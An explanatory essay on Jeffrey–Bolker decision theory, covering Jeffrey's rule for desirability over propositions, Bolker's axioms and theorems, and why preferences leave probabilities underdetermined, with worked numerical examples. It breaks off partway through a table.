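# Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory: probability and desirability over propositions, and why preferences do not fix the probabilities

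## Propositions in place of acts, states and outcomes

Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory is a mathematical account of how a rational agent's beliefs and preferences fit together. Most accounts of rational choice distinguish between acts an agent may choose, states of the world she cannot control, and outcomes she cares about. Richard Jeffrey replaced all three with propositions, such as "It will rain tomorrow" or "I take my umbrella". A proposition is anything that can be true or false and can be combined with others using "and", "or" and "not". An agent believes propositions to various degrees, and would welcome the truth of some more than others.

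The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that probabilities and desirabilities can represent any well-behaved ranking of propositions. But many different assignments of these numbers usually represent the same ranking, and they may differ even on which of two events is more likely. Writers on the theory have disagreed ever since about whether knowing all of an agent's preferences would be enough to know her beliefs, and about how much it matters if it isn't.

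### Probability, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists represent how firmly an agent holds a belief by a number between 0 and 1, called a probability. An agent who is 60 per cent confident of rain gives rain a probability of 0.6. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much she values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

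An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* concerns a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella she stays dry but encumbered, which has utility 5 in any weather. Without it she gets wet (utility 0) or walks dry and free (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. Utilities must therefore carry information about the distances between outcomes as well as their order. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes what she should do, so in most theories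 the zero and the unit of the scale are conventional, as they are for temperature.

We don't observe these numbers directly in the walker's mind, so theorists usually start from her preferences and prove a representation theorem: if the preferences obey certain axioms, then there are probabilities and utilities such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

### Savage's model

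The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954. In his model, a state is a way the world might be in matters outside the agent's control, and an outcome is something good or bad that may happen to her. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. For example, strolling without an umbrella is the function that assigns a very comfortable stroll to "no rain" and a miserable wet one to "rain". Each state s has a probability P(s), and each outcome o has a utility u(o). The value of an act f is the sum of P(s) × u(f(s)) over all states s, where f(s) is the outcome that f assigns to s.

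Savage requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, including those that correspond to nothing she could do. Philosophers call this the rectangular field assumption. The decision table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has two states, rain and no rain, and three outcomes: a very comfortable stroll, a comfortable one and a miserable wet one. There are therefore nine functions, two of which are strolling with an umbrella and strolling without one. The other seven include the constant function on which she has a miserable wet stroll even if no rain falls. With ten states and ten outcomes, she must rank ten billion functions.

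If someone would rather receive a prize if a coin lands heads than receive the same prize if it lands tails, she evidently thinks heads likelier. Savage defined comparative belief by such preferences. He required a ranking of all functions from states to outcomes because it includes a comparison of this kind for any two events. From preferences that obey his axioms, he could derive exactly one probability function, and utilities that are fixed once their zero and unit are chosen.

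Savage's rectangular field causes a problem when outcomes are described properly. Savage needs the value of an outcome to be the same in whichever state it occurs. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather" rather than just "I drink lemonade this weekend". But the rectangular field then contains an act that gives the agent lemonade in hot weather in the state where the weather is cold. The more carefully one describes the outcomes, the more of the required acts are contradictory. Some philosophers, including James Dreier, have argued that this matters less than it seems, but it is at least odd to ask a rational person how she ranks an impossible act.

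Savage's axioms are also plausible only if the probabilities of the states do not depend on which act the agent chooses. A smoker deciding whether to quit cares how long she will live, so the natural states are different lengths of life. But quitting changes their probabilities, so she must find other states, such as how her body tends to react to smoke. The theorist therefore has to know which things the agent thinks are independent of her acts before he can measure her beliefs.

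A further difficulty is distinguishing outcomes from everything else. One of Savage's examples of an outcome is a refreshing swim with friends. But Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that a swimmer may get cramp and drown. How much someone wants this supposed outcome therefore already depends on her beliefs about how likely these things are. Broome grants that a workable line can often be drawn in practical problems, and that complete possible worlds might serve as true outcomes. But he doubts that the distinction holds up in principle, and he thinks it unwise to rest conclusions on a theory that assumes it.

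### One algebra for belief and desire

In Jeffrey's theory, beliefs and preferences range over a single Boolean algebra of propositions instead of separate acts, states and outcomes. A Boolean algebra contains the negation of every member and the "or" of any two members, and therefore their "and" as well. It includes T, the proposition that is certain to be true, and F, the one that cannot be true. The agent has a probability P for each proposition and a desirability U for each except F and any others she is certain are false. We can picture a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so "A or B" is the union of the sets for A and B.

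Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, interprets preferring one proposition to another as preferring to learn that the first is true. As Jeffrey remarks in the chapter *Decision*, you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that you cannot affect the weather. Acts are the propositions that the agent has the power to make true. This takes some getting used to, since she seems to assess her own options as a third person might. Critics have also built cases, the best known being Newcomb's problem, in which an act is welcome news but does no good.

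One rule connects probability and desirability. If A and B are incompatible, meaning that they cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Dividing by the denominator, which is the probability of "A or B", turns P(A) and P(B) into the probabilities of A and of B given that one of them is true. The desirability of a proposition is therefore the value the agent expects, given that it is true. Since the two weights are positive and add up to 1, the desirability of "A or B" lies between those of A and B, or equals both if they are the same.

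In the swimming example, suppose the agent assigns probability 0.5 to swimming with her friends and 0.5 to staying at home. Swimming without cramp has probability 0.45 and desirability 10, while swimming and getting cramp has probability 0.05 and desirability −30. The desirability of swimming is then (0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × −30) / 0.5 = 3 / 0.5 = 6. If staying at home has desirability 2, the same rule gives T a desirability of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, which is the value of the status quo given her current expectations. News that she will swim is better than this, and news that she will stay at home is worse.

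The products of probability and desirability in these sums define the value measure, v = P × U.

| Proposition | P | U | v = P × U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim without cramp | 0.45 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Swim with cramp | 0.05 | −30 | −1.5 |
| Swim | 0.50 | 6 | 3.0 |
| No swim | 0.50 | 2 | 1.0 |
| T | 1.00 | 4 | 4.0 |

For incompatible propositions, the values in the P and v columns add to give the value of their disjunction. In the v column, for example, 4.5 and −1.5 make 3.0, and 3.0 and 1.0 make 4.0. The values in the U column do not add, but each equals v divided by P. Broome regards v as a convenient construction rather than a third attitude beside belief and desire. Unlike a probability, v can be negative.

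The −30 for cramp is a probability-weighted average, like the 6 for the swim. Suppose that "swim, cramp and drown" has probability 0.001 and desirability −1,010, while "swim and cramp but survive" has probability 0.049 and desirability −10. Multiplying each probability by its desirability gives −1.01 and −0.49, which add up to −1.5 as before, and dividing by the total probability of 0.05 gives −30. Drowning can be divided further, according to who sees it happen or who is left behind. In Bolker's version of the theory the algebra is atomless, so every proposition except F divides into more specific ones without end, and no proposition has a desirability that is independent of the agent's beliefs.

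Because v is additive, a proposition's total does not depend on how the agent divides it. She can divide the swim by cramp, water temperature or which friends come, and if her numbers are coherent the total is 3.0 every time. Joyce calls this partition invariance and thinks any reasonable theory of choice must have it. Savage's formula is sure to give the right answer only when outcomes are described so finely that the state and the act together settle everything the agent cares about. Real decisions almost never meet that condition. People decide whether to go swimming with a rough idea of what might happen, and Jeffrey's rule applies to the problem as they see it.

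The rule also allows someone to prefer A to B without preferring the falsity of B to the falsity of A. Jeffrey's example in *Decision* uses the motto "death before dishonour". Let A be "you are dead tomorrow" and B "you are dishonoured today", for someone who means to die rather than live with dishonour. She gives probability 0.33 to each of three cases: death with dishonour (desirability 0), death without it (1) and neither (10). Life with dishonour has probability 0.01 and desirability −100. By the rule, A has desirability 0.5 and B about −2.9, so she prefers death to dishonour. But she also prefers the falsity of A, with desirability about 6.8, to the falsity of B, with desirability 5.5. If she learned that she would be alive tomorrow, she could be almost certain that she had not been dishonoured, but if she learned only that she had not been dishonoured, there would still be an even chance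 that she would be dead tomorrow.

### Why Jeffrey gave up gambles

Savage's theory and its predecessors all use gambles, which tie outcomes to conditions the theorist chooses. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004) reconstructs how the philosopher Frank Ramsey used them. Ramsey looks for a proposition N whose truth does not matter to the agent in itself, and compares "sun if N, snow if not" with "snow if N, sun if not". If she prefers one kind of weather to the other but finds the two gambles equally good, her probability for N must be one half. Ramsey then uses gambles on N to find the prospect midway between two others, and repeats this step to build a scale of desirability.

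The scale determines her remaining degrees of belief. Suppose sun has value 10 and snow has value 0, and the election result does not affect how much she values either. Suppose also that she is indifferent between "sun if Labour wins, snow if not" and something with value 7. Then her probability that Labour wins is (7 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.7.

Jeffrey objects that no election or coin toss can determine the weather. For example, an agent might be asked to rank a gamble that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads and snow if it lands tails. She knows that the toss cannot affect the weather, so to rank the gamble as a real prospect she must set aside her beliefs about causes. Bradley explains that this is a serious problem because persuading her that such a gamble was on offer would change the beliefs being measured, and the change might affect the result. According to Broome, Jeffrey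 thought the main advantage of his own theory was that it leaves the agent's beliefs about causes unchanged.

Suppose the agent is sure that tomorrow will be either fine (desirability 10) or snowy (desirability 0), gives fine weather a probability of 0.8, and thinks a certain coin is fair and unconnected with the weather. A gamble in which the coin controlled the weather, making it fine on heads and snowy on tails, would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Jeffrey's algebra contains no such gamble. The closest proposition it contains is "heads and fine, or tails and snowy". The two parts of this proposition have probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, so its desirability is (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5 = 8. The coin's probability cancels, which leaves fine and snowy weighted by the agent's own odds of four to one. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions joined by "or" keep the probabilities the agent already gives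 them, and nobody may assign them new ones.

Bradley replies on Ramsey's behalf that the agent need not believe in magic coins. An experimenter can ask her which of various possibilities she would prefer to be true, and she can answer by considering what she would want if such gambles were reliable. This answers the charge that Ramsey's method tampers with beliefs, but Bradley accepts that the evidence is then the agent's reports about her preferences rather than her observable choices, so the method no longer lets us infer beliefs from behaviour alone. For those who accept such reports as evidence, Jeffrey's objection is weaker than it first appears, though his theory still does not require the agent to make judgments about causal arrangements she thinks impossible.

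Ramsey and Savage used gambles to find which of two events an agent considers more probable, by moving a prize from one event to the other. Without gambles, her preference ranking contains less information and so constrains her probabilities and desirabilities less tightly.

### From Ramsey to Jeffrey's second edition

Ramsey only sketched the proof in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", because he thought working out the details would be like computing to seven decimal places a result valid to two. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an axiomatic treatment of utility for lotteries whose probabilities are given in advance. Savage published *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954 and noted there how little influence Ramsey had had. Jeffrey published *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, with a second edition in 1983. The idea and the interpretation were his, but Bolker proved,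 in papers of 1966 and 1967, that preferences of the right kind have a representation in Jeffrey's form. Economists have mostly stayed with Savage, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one of the main reasons may be that preferences do not fix the probabilities in Bolker's theorem.

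## Bolker's theorem: from a ranking of propositions to probability and desirability

In the swimming example we started with probabilities and desirabilities and worked out which propositions the agent prefers. Bolker's theorem goes in the other direction. It starts with only a ranking of propositions and gives conditions under which some probability and some desirability produce that ranking.

In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* (2000), Bolker recalls that he first studied such rankings hoping to prove theorems about an algebra that physicists use in quantum mechanics, and that he never came close. The theorems he did prove appeared in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966). A measure is a function whose values add over incompatible propositions, as those of P and v do, and desirability is the quotient v/P. In *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978), Jeffrey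 remarked that Bolker's theorem predated *The Logic of Decision* and made it possible.

### The algebra and the ranking

The propositions in the theorem form a Boolean algebra that is complete and atomless. An algebra is complete if it contains the "or" of any collection of incompatible members, even an infinite one. For example, if it contains "the first head comes on toss n" for every n, it must also contain "a head comes on some toss". An algebra is atomless if every proposition except F can be divided without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy justifies this condition with an imaginary coin. Any way for a proposition to be true divides in two according to how the coin would land if someone tossed it, and a second toss would divide each half again. Because the algebra is atomless, no proposition in it completely describes a single possible world, and philosophers disagree about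 whether that is acceptable.

Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, give an example that makes such an algebra easier to picture. The state of the world is a number between 0 and 1, and each proposition corresponds to a region and is true if the number falls in it. The probability of a region is its total length. The agent gets something worth 0 if the number is in the lowest third, 1/2 if it is in the middle third and 1 if it is in the top third. The region from 0.5 to 0.9 has probability 0.4. About 0.167 of its length is in the middle third and 0.233 in the top third, so its desirability is (0.167 × 0.5 + 0.233 × 1) / 0.4, or about 0.79. We can always cut a region of positive length into shorter ones. If we also treat two regions as the same proposition when they differ only by a set of length zero, the algebra is complete and atomless.

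The agent ranks every proposition in the algebra except F. We write A ≽ B if she likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B if she prefers A to B, and A ∼ B if she is indifferent between them. Her ranking must be transitive, so that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. It must also be complete, which for a ranking means that she can compare any two of these propositions.

Hardly anyone has preferences that extensive. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, holds that a theorem of Bolker's kind needs only two purely structural assumptions, a completeness axiom and a condition like atomlessness. He thinks both are plausible as conditions on how an agent's preferences could be extended. On this reading, her actual ranking may have gaps, as long as she could fill them without violating the other axioms.

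Bolker also assumes that the ranking is continuous. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be propositions each of which entails the next, and let A be their disjunction. If B ≻ A ≻ C, then B ≻ Aₙ ≻ C for all large enough n. For instance, Aₙ might be "the bus comes within n minutes", so that A is "the bus comes eventually". If the agent prefers a lift to the bus coming eventually, then for large enough n she also prefers a lift to the bus coming within n minutes. The same condition applies to sequences that become more specific, provided they do not shrink to F. Without it, the ranking could jump at the limit in a way that no additive measure could reproduce. Samet and Schmeidler use a related condition, adapted from Savage. If the agent prefers one proposition to another, it must be possible to divide all the possibilities into finitely many pieces so small that changing either proposition within any one piece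 leaves the preference as it was.

### Averaging

Under the averaging axiom, for any two incompatible propositions A and B, if A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B, and if A ∼ B, then A ∼ (A or B) ∼ B. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, calls this the central axiom of the theory and justifies it on the grounds that a prospect will come true in one of several ways, so it cannot be better than the best of them or worse than the worst. In Samet and Schmeidler's example, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal. News that the paper has been either accepted or rejected is less welcome to her than news that it has been accepted, and more welcome than news that it has been rejected.

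If B is the negation of A, then "A or B" is T, so T always lies between a proposition and its negation in the ranking. The two therefore cannot both be good news. A patient who has waited weeks for a test result may be relieved to hear either answer, but she welcomes the end of the waiting, which is a different proposition from "the result is positive" or "the result is negative".

Averaging resembles the independence axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but it is much weaker. Independence requires that if an agent prefers A to B, then for any C and any positive probability p, she also prefers a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A. Bolker's theory does not require an agent who prefers A to B to prefer "A or C" to "B or C". Suppose that A, B and C are mutually exclusive and have desirabilities 2, 1 and 10 and probabilities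 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Then "A or C" has desirability (0.6 + 1) / 0.4 = 4, while "B or C" has desirability (0.1 + 1) / 0.2 = 5.5. The agent prefers A to B but "B or C" to "A or C", because C has a probability of one half given "B or C" and only one quarter given "A or C".

Independence is also the axiom that people seem to violate most often. The best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. Independence forbids this pair of preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, averaging does not directly conflict with them, since it only compares a disjunction with its own parts. But if someone cares only about the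 money and obeys all of Bolker's axioms, Jeffrey's rule gives her the same values as ordinary expected utility, so she will not have Allais's preferences.

### Impartiality and the test for equal probability

We can learn little from averaging alone about how probable the agent thinks anything is. To find that out from her ranking, we can take two incompatible propositions A and B that she ranks equally, and a third proposition C, incompatible with both, that she ranks higher or lower than them. We then ask her to compare "A or C" with "B or C".

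Suppose that U(A) = U(B) = 0 and U(C) = 1, with P(A) = 0.2, P(B) = 0.3 and P(C) = 0.1. By Jeffrey's rule,

U(A or C) = (0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33

U(B or C) = (0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

If she thought A and B equally probable, the two sums would be the same and she would be indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". She prefers "A or C". C is the good news, and A dilutes it less than B does, so we can infer that she thinks A less probable than B.

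We could have reached the same conclusion about A and B with a different third proposition, D, which has desirability −2 and probability 0.2. Then "A or D" has desirability −0.4 / 0.4 = −1, and "B or D" has desirability −0.4 / 0.5 = −0.8. This time she prefers the disjunction with B, because B is more probable than A and so D gets less weight in the average.

Impartiality is the axiom that the test gives the same answer whichever third proposition is used. Suppose that A, B and C are pairwise incompatible, that A ∼ B but not A ∼ C, and that (A or C) ∼ (B or C). Then (A or D) ∼ (B or D) for every D that is incompatible with A and B.

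Samet and Schmeidler's version of this axiom also covers propositions that overlap, so we can check the test in a case where we already know the answer. Eve does not care who handles her paper, so she likes "the journal accepts it" and "the journal accepts it and Alice handles it" equally. The second entails the first, so it cannot be more probable. If we add "the journal asks for a revision", which is worse than acceptance, to each as an alternative, Eve should prefer "acceptance or revision" to "acceptance with Alice or revision", since acceptance is more likely given the first, as we should expect if the test measures probability.

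Savage's fourth postulate is a similar axiom. He compares two events by asking which one the agent would rather have a prize depend on, and the postulate requires the answer to be the same whether the prize is a holiday or a pencil. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the reason that the choice of prize does not affect how likely the events are.

Savage's test can compare the probabilities of any two events, but Bolker's only works for propositions that the agent likes equally. In the swimming example, swimming and not swimming each have probability 0.5, but the agent prefers to swim, so Bolker's test cannot compare them. This restriction is one reason different probabilities can fit the same ranking.

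### Whether impartiality begs the question

Impartiality is much less obvious than averaging. In the 1965 edition of his book, Jeffrey wrote that "the axiom is there because we need it" and justified it by the plausibility of the result he wanted to derive from it.

Broome explains that the impartiality axiom is unsatisfactory because its justification relies on expected utility theory, which the axioms are supposed to support. An agent should be indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" exactly when A and B are equally probable, because the desirability of a disjunction is the average of the desirabilities of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. That weighted average is already expected utility theory. Broome replies that Savage's fourth postulate has the same problem, since we can only explain why Savage's gambles reveal probabilities by assuming that the value of a gamble is a weighted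 average. He concludes that the two axioms are equally unsatisfactory. Bradley agrees that both rely on expected utility theory, and he counts it as an advantage of his own approach, which uses conditional prospects, that it hardly does so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that any reasonable person would nevertheless satisfy impartiality. Suppose you like p and q equally and like r more than either. If you thought p less probable than q, you would prefer "p or r" to "q or r", because it gives you a better chance of r. If you are indifferent between them, you must think p and q equally probable, so you should also be indifferent when some other proposition replaces r.

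This argument assumes only that you have degrees of belief and that, when two prospects can each turn out in a better or a worse way, you prefer the one with the better chance of turning out well. Someone could accept this and still doubt that she should weigh desirabilities by probabilities in every case, as Jeffrey's rule requires. So I think Broome's complaint is right but slightly too strong as a criticism of the axiom. The argument's main weakness is that it starts from degrees of belief, so it will not persuade anyone who takes preferences as basic. Still, every ranking that Jeffrey's rule generates from a probability and a desirability satisfies both averaging and impartiality. If we only want to know which rankings the rule can describe, we need both axioms, and it doesn't matter that we found one of them by working backwards.

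### The existence theorem

Let the algebra be complete and atomless, and let ≽ be a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of all its members except F that satisfies averaging and impartiality. Bolker proved that there is then a probability measure P and a signed measure v such that, for all A and B other than F,

A ≽ B if and only if v(A)/P(A) ≥ v(B)/P(B).

A signed measure is one that can take negative values. We can now define the desirability of A as U(A) = v(A)/P(A). Since v and P are both additive, for incompatible A and B we have

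U(A or B) = [v(A) + v(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)] = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)],

which is Jeffrey's rule. In the first section of this account we took the rule for granted, but here it follows from the axioms.

Bolker (1967) presented the theorem to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* and compared Jeffrey's model with the classical ones. Researchers still use this work. For example, *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends the framework to agents who refine their values, using Bolker's conditions of ordering, continuity, averaging and impartiality.

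Joyce points out that the desirabilities in a representation of this kind fill an interval. The swimming example shows why. Swimming has probability 0.5 and desirability 6, and staying at home has probability 0.5 and desirability 2. If we divide "no swim" by something that doesn't matter to the agent, such as a series of coin tosses, and join a part of it with probability p to "swim", the disjunction has desirability (3 + 2p) / (0.5 + p). This is 6 when p is 0, about 5.3 when p is 0.1, about 4.7 when p is 0.25, and 4 when p is 0.5 and the disjunction is T. Every value between 6 and 4 occurs for some p. An algebra with only a few propositions would leave large gaps, and the ranking would then constrain the numbers much less.

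### Propositions with probability zero

In Bolker's theorem, only F has probability zero. Suppose that A ≻ B but P(B) = 0. Then v(B) = P(B)U(B) is also zero, so adding B to A changes neither v nor P. Hence U(A or B) = U(A), and the agent is indifferent between A and "A or B". But averaging requires her to prefer A. Broome notes that infinite values of v are impossible for a similar reason.

In the example with a number between 0 and 1, the proposition that the number is exactly 0.5 has length zero and so probability zero. It is not a contradiction, but it cannot have its own place in the ranking. According to Broome, Bolker defended this by saying that we can leave out of the algebra any proposition to which the agent gives probability zero. Samet and Schmeidler keep these propositions in the algebra but do not rank them. They identify these propositions from the agent's preferences as the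 events that never affect a comparison when added to or removed from either side.

Broome accepts that Bolker's solution may be all right for one person. But he wants to use the theory for a group of people who all rank the same propositions. If one of them is certain something will not happen and another thinks it might, no single algebra is right for both. Assuming a common algebra therefore means assuming that everyone gives probability zero to the same things.

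Joyce raises a problem that applies even to one person. Once an agent is certain that she will perform act A, P(A) is 1, so A has the same desirability as T. Her preference for A over T has disappeared simply because she has made up her mind. The alternatives to A have probability zero and so have no desirability. Jeffrey replied that we should distinguish her desirabilities before she decides from those afterwards, and that the value of T may change between the two. We can then still say that the decision has made her better off by her own standards.

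Joyce thinks this is right as far as it goes, but it does not help an agent compare the options she has rejected. A walker who is certain that she will take her umbrella may still want to say, as her present view and not as a report of what she used to think, that staying at home would have been better than going out without one. Joyce therefore replaces the ordinary conditional probability in Jeffrey's rule with a Rényi–Popper measure, which can specify how probable things are given a proposition that has probability zero. This requires a new theorem, because Bolker's does not cover such propositions.

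### How the proof works

In his paper of 2000, Bolker explains the idea of the proof using a function that he named after Jeffrey. For any number x and any proposition A, let

j(x, A) = xP(A) − v(A).

Since v(A) = P(A)U(A), this equals P(A) × (x − U(A)), which is zero when x is the desirability of A, positive when x is higher and negative when x is lower. In the earlier example, the function for "swim" is 0.5x − 3, which is zero when x is 6, and the function for "no swim" is 0.5x − 1, which is zero when x is 2. Their sum is x − 4, which is the function for T and is zero when x is 4.

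This function has two properties that matter for the proof. For a fixed x it is a signed measure, so j(x, A or B) = j(x, A) + j(x, B) when A and B are incompatible. For a fixed A it increases with x and is zero exactly once. If we rank propositions by the x at which a function with these properties is zero, the ranking satisfies averaging. For example, suppose A and B are incompatible, and the function is zero at x = 6 for A and at x = 2 for B. When x is 6, j(x, A) is zero and j(x, B) is positive, so j(x, A or B) is positive. When x is 2, j(x, B) is zero and j(x, A) is negative, so j(x, A or B) is negative. Therefore j(x, A or B) is zero at some x between 2 and 6.

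Bolker proved the converse in his thesis. If a ranking satisfies averaging and some continuity assumptions, then some function j with these two properties produces it. Roughly, we can think of x as a level in the ranking and look for a measure that is negative for propositions above that level, positive for those below it and zero for those on it. Averaging guarantees that the "or" of two incompatible propositions above the level is also above it, just as the sum of two negative numbers is negative.

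At this stage we have a measure for each level, but these measures need not come from a single probability and a single v. For example, suppose that P and Q are two different probability measures, and let

j(x, A) = xP(A) + x³Q(A) − v(A).

This also increases with x and is additive, so the ranking it produces satisfies averaging. Now take four incompatible propositions with the following values.

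| Proposition | P | Q | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

A and B are both at level 0. The level x of "A or C" solves 0.2x + 0.3x³ = 0.5, and the level of "B or C" solves 0.3x + 0.2x³ = 0.5. Both solutions are 1, so the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", and by the test A and B are equally probable. But if we use D instead of C, "A or D" is at level 2 and "B or D" is at about 2.2, so the test implies that A and B are not equally probable. This ranking always satisfies averaging, but no single probability could represent the agent, because how much A counts compared with B depends on the proposition they are combined with.

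To show that impartiality excludes all rankings like this one, Bolker considers the measures j(x, ·) for all levels x. We can add measures and multiply them by numbers, so they form a vector space, and we can ask how many dimensions this family spans. If j(x, A) = xP(A) − v(A), every member of the family is a combination of P and v, so the family spans two dimensions. In the example with the cube it spans three, because we also need Q. Bolker proved that the ranking is impartial if and only if the family spans exactly two dimensions. He calls this the heart of the proof.

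One direction is easy to check. Suppose A and B are both at level a, so j(a, A) = j(a, B) = 0, and "A or C" and "B or C" are both at some other level c. Then j(c, A) + j(c, C) = j(c, B) + j(c, C) = 0, so j(c, A) = j(c, B). If the family spans only two dimensions, the measure for any other level d is a combination of the measures for a and c, so A and B have the same value on it too. Therefore, if "A or D" is at level d, so is "B or D", and the ranking is impartial. This argument fails with a third dimension. In the table, A and B have the same value at levels 0 and 1 but not at level 2.

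The other direction is harder, because we have to show that a third dimension always leads to a violation of impartiality. The algebra must contain enough propositions to serve as A, B, C and D, and it helps that the algebra is atomless. In his 1966 paper, Bolker cites a 1940 theorem by the mathematician Liapounoff about the values that several atomless measures can take together. If the measures take two different combinations of values on propositions in the algebra, they also take every combination on the straight line between them.

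Bolker thinks that averaging alone gives too little structure, but he is not sure that decision theorists should stop at two dimensions. He has asked whether there are interesting rankings that span three dimensions, and which axiom would replace impartiality for them. He has also asked what the function j means for decision theory. We only need to know where j is zero to recover the desirabilities, and he leaves open whether we can learn anything useful about the agent from its other values.

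We still need to find P and v. Since j(x, A) increases with x, subtracting the measure for a lower level from the measure for a higher one gives a measure that is positive for every proposition. Dividing it by its value for T gives a probability. In the swimming example, the difference between the measures for levels 7 and 5 is 1 for "swim", 1 for "no swim" and 2 for T, and dividing by 2 gives back the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 1. For v we can take any measure in the same two-dimensional space that is not a multiple of P and has the right sign. But the space may contain other positive measures that are not multiples of P, and each would also give a probability that fits the ranking. Bolker notes that P is unique only when there are none.

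## How probability and desirability can be exchanged without changing any preference

The space usually contains other positive measures, so one ranking fits many probabilities, each with its own desirabilities. Bolker proved a second theorem, on uniqueness, that describes all of these pairs.

### The uniqueness theorem

Suppose that P and v represent an agent's ranking of a complete atomless algebra. As Broome states the theorem, another probability P′ and signed measure v′ represent the same ranking if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

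v′ = av + bP

P′ = cv + dP,

where ad − bc is positive, cv(T) + d = 1, and cv(X) + dP(X) is positive for every proposition X except F. The last two conditions make P′ a probability that is 1 for T and positive for everything except F. The first condition prevents the change from turning the ranking upside down.

Dividing v′ by P′ gives the new desirability:

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d).

Mathematicians call this a fractional linear transformation. If c is 0, then d must be 1, so P′ is the same as P and U′ = aU + b, where a > 0. This is the familiar freedom to choose a zero and a unit for utility. If c is not 0, the probabilities change too.

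To see that every preference survives, take any two propositions X and Y and subtract their new desirabilities. After we put both over a common denominator and cancel, we have

U′(X) − U′(Y) = (ad − bc) × [U(X) − U(Y)] / [(cU(X) + d)(cU(Y) + d)].

Each factor in the denominator is positive, because cU(X) + d equals P′(X) divided by P(X). Since ad − bc is also positive, U′(X) − U′(Y) has the same sign as U(X) − U(Y), so the agent prefers X to Y on the new numbers exactly when she does on the old ones. The new numbers also satisfy Jeffrey's rule, because P′ and v′ are sums of additive measures and are therefore additive.

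No other pairs fit, though this is less obvious. Suppose that P′ and v′ represent the same ranking as P and v, and choose a proposition in the middle of the ranking, with desirability x under the first pair and x′ under the second. Bolker's function j at level x, which is xP − v, is negative for propositions ranked above this level, zero for those on it and positive for those below. The same is true of x′P′ − v′, so the two measures have the same sign for every proposition.

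Then x′P′ − v′ must be a multiple of xP − v. Suppose instead that xP − v and x′P′ − v′ had the values 1 and 2 for one proposition, and −1 and −3 for another. The values halfway between these are 0 and −0.5, and by Liapounoff's theorem some proposition has them. It would be on the chosen level according to P and v but above it according to P′ and v′, which is impossible if both pairs represent the same ranking. The same argument at another level gives a second equation, and we can solve the two for P′ and v′ as linear combinations of P and v.

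### The exchange with the status quo at zero

The formulas are simpler if we choose the zero of both scales so that U(T) and U′(T) are 0. Positive desirability then means that a proposition is better news than nothing at all, and negative desirability that it is worse. Since v(T) and v′(T) are also 0, b must be 0 and d must be 1, which leaves

P′ = P + cv = P(1 + cU)

U′ = aU / (1 + cU).

The number a only sets the unit of desirability, so we can let it be 1. The transformation then multiplies each probability by 1 + cU and divides each desirability by the same factor, so their product v does not change. If c is positive, good news becomes more probable, bad news becomes less probable, and both become less desirable. The probabilities still add up to 1 because the total increase equals the total decrease.

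Eve is waiting to hear about her paper. Let A be "the journal rejects it", B "the journal accepts it" and C "the journal asks for a revision". These are all the possibilities, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and desirabilities −1/2, 1 and −1/3. We assume that nothing else matters to her, so every part of A is as desirable as A, and similarly for B and C. Multiplying each probability by the corresponding desirability gives v = −0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, which add up to 0 as they should.

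Now let c be 1. We add the v column to the P column to get the new probabilities, then divide v by the new probabilities to get the new desirabilities. The table lists the seven propositions we can build from A, B and C, with the best first.

| Proposition | v | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B or C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| A or B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
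| T | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
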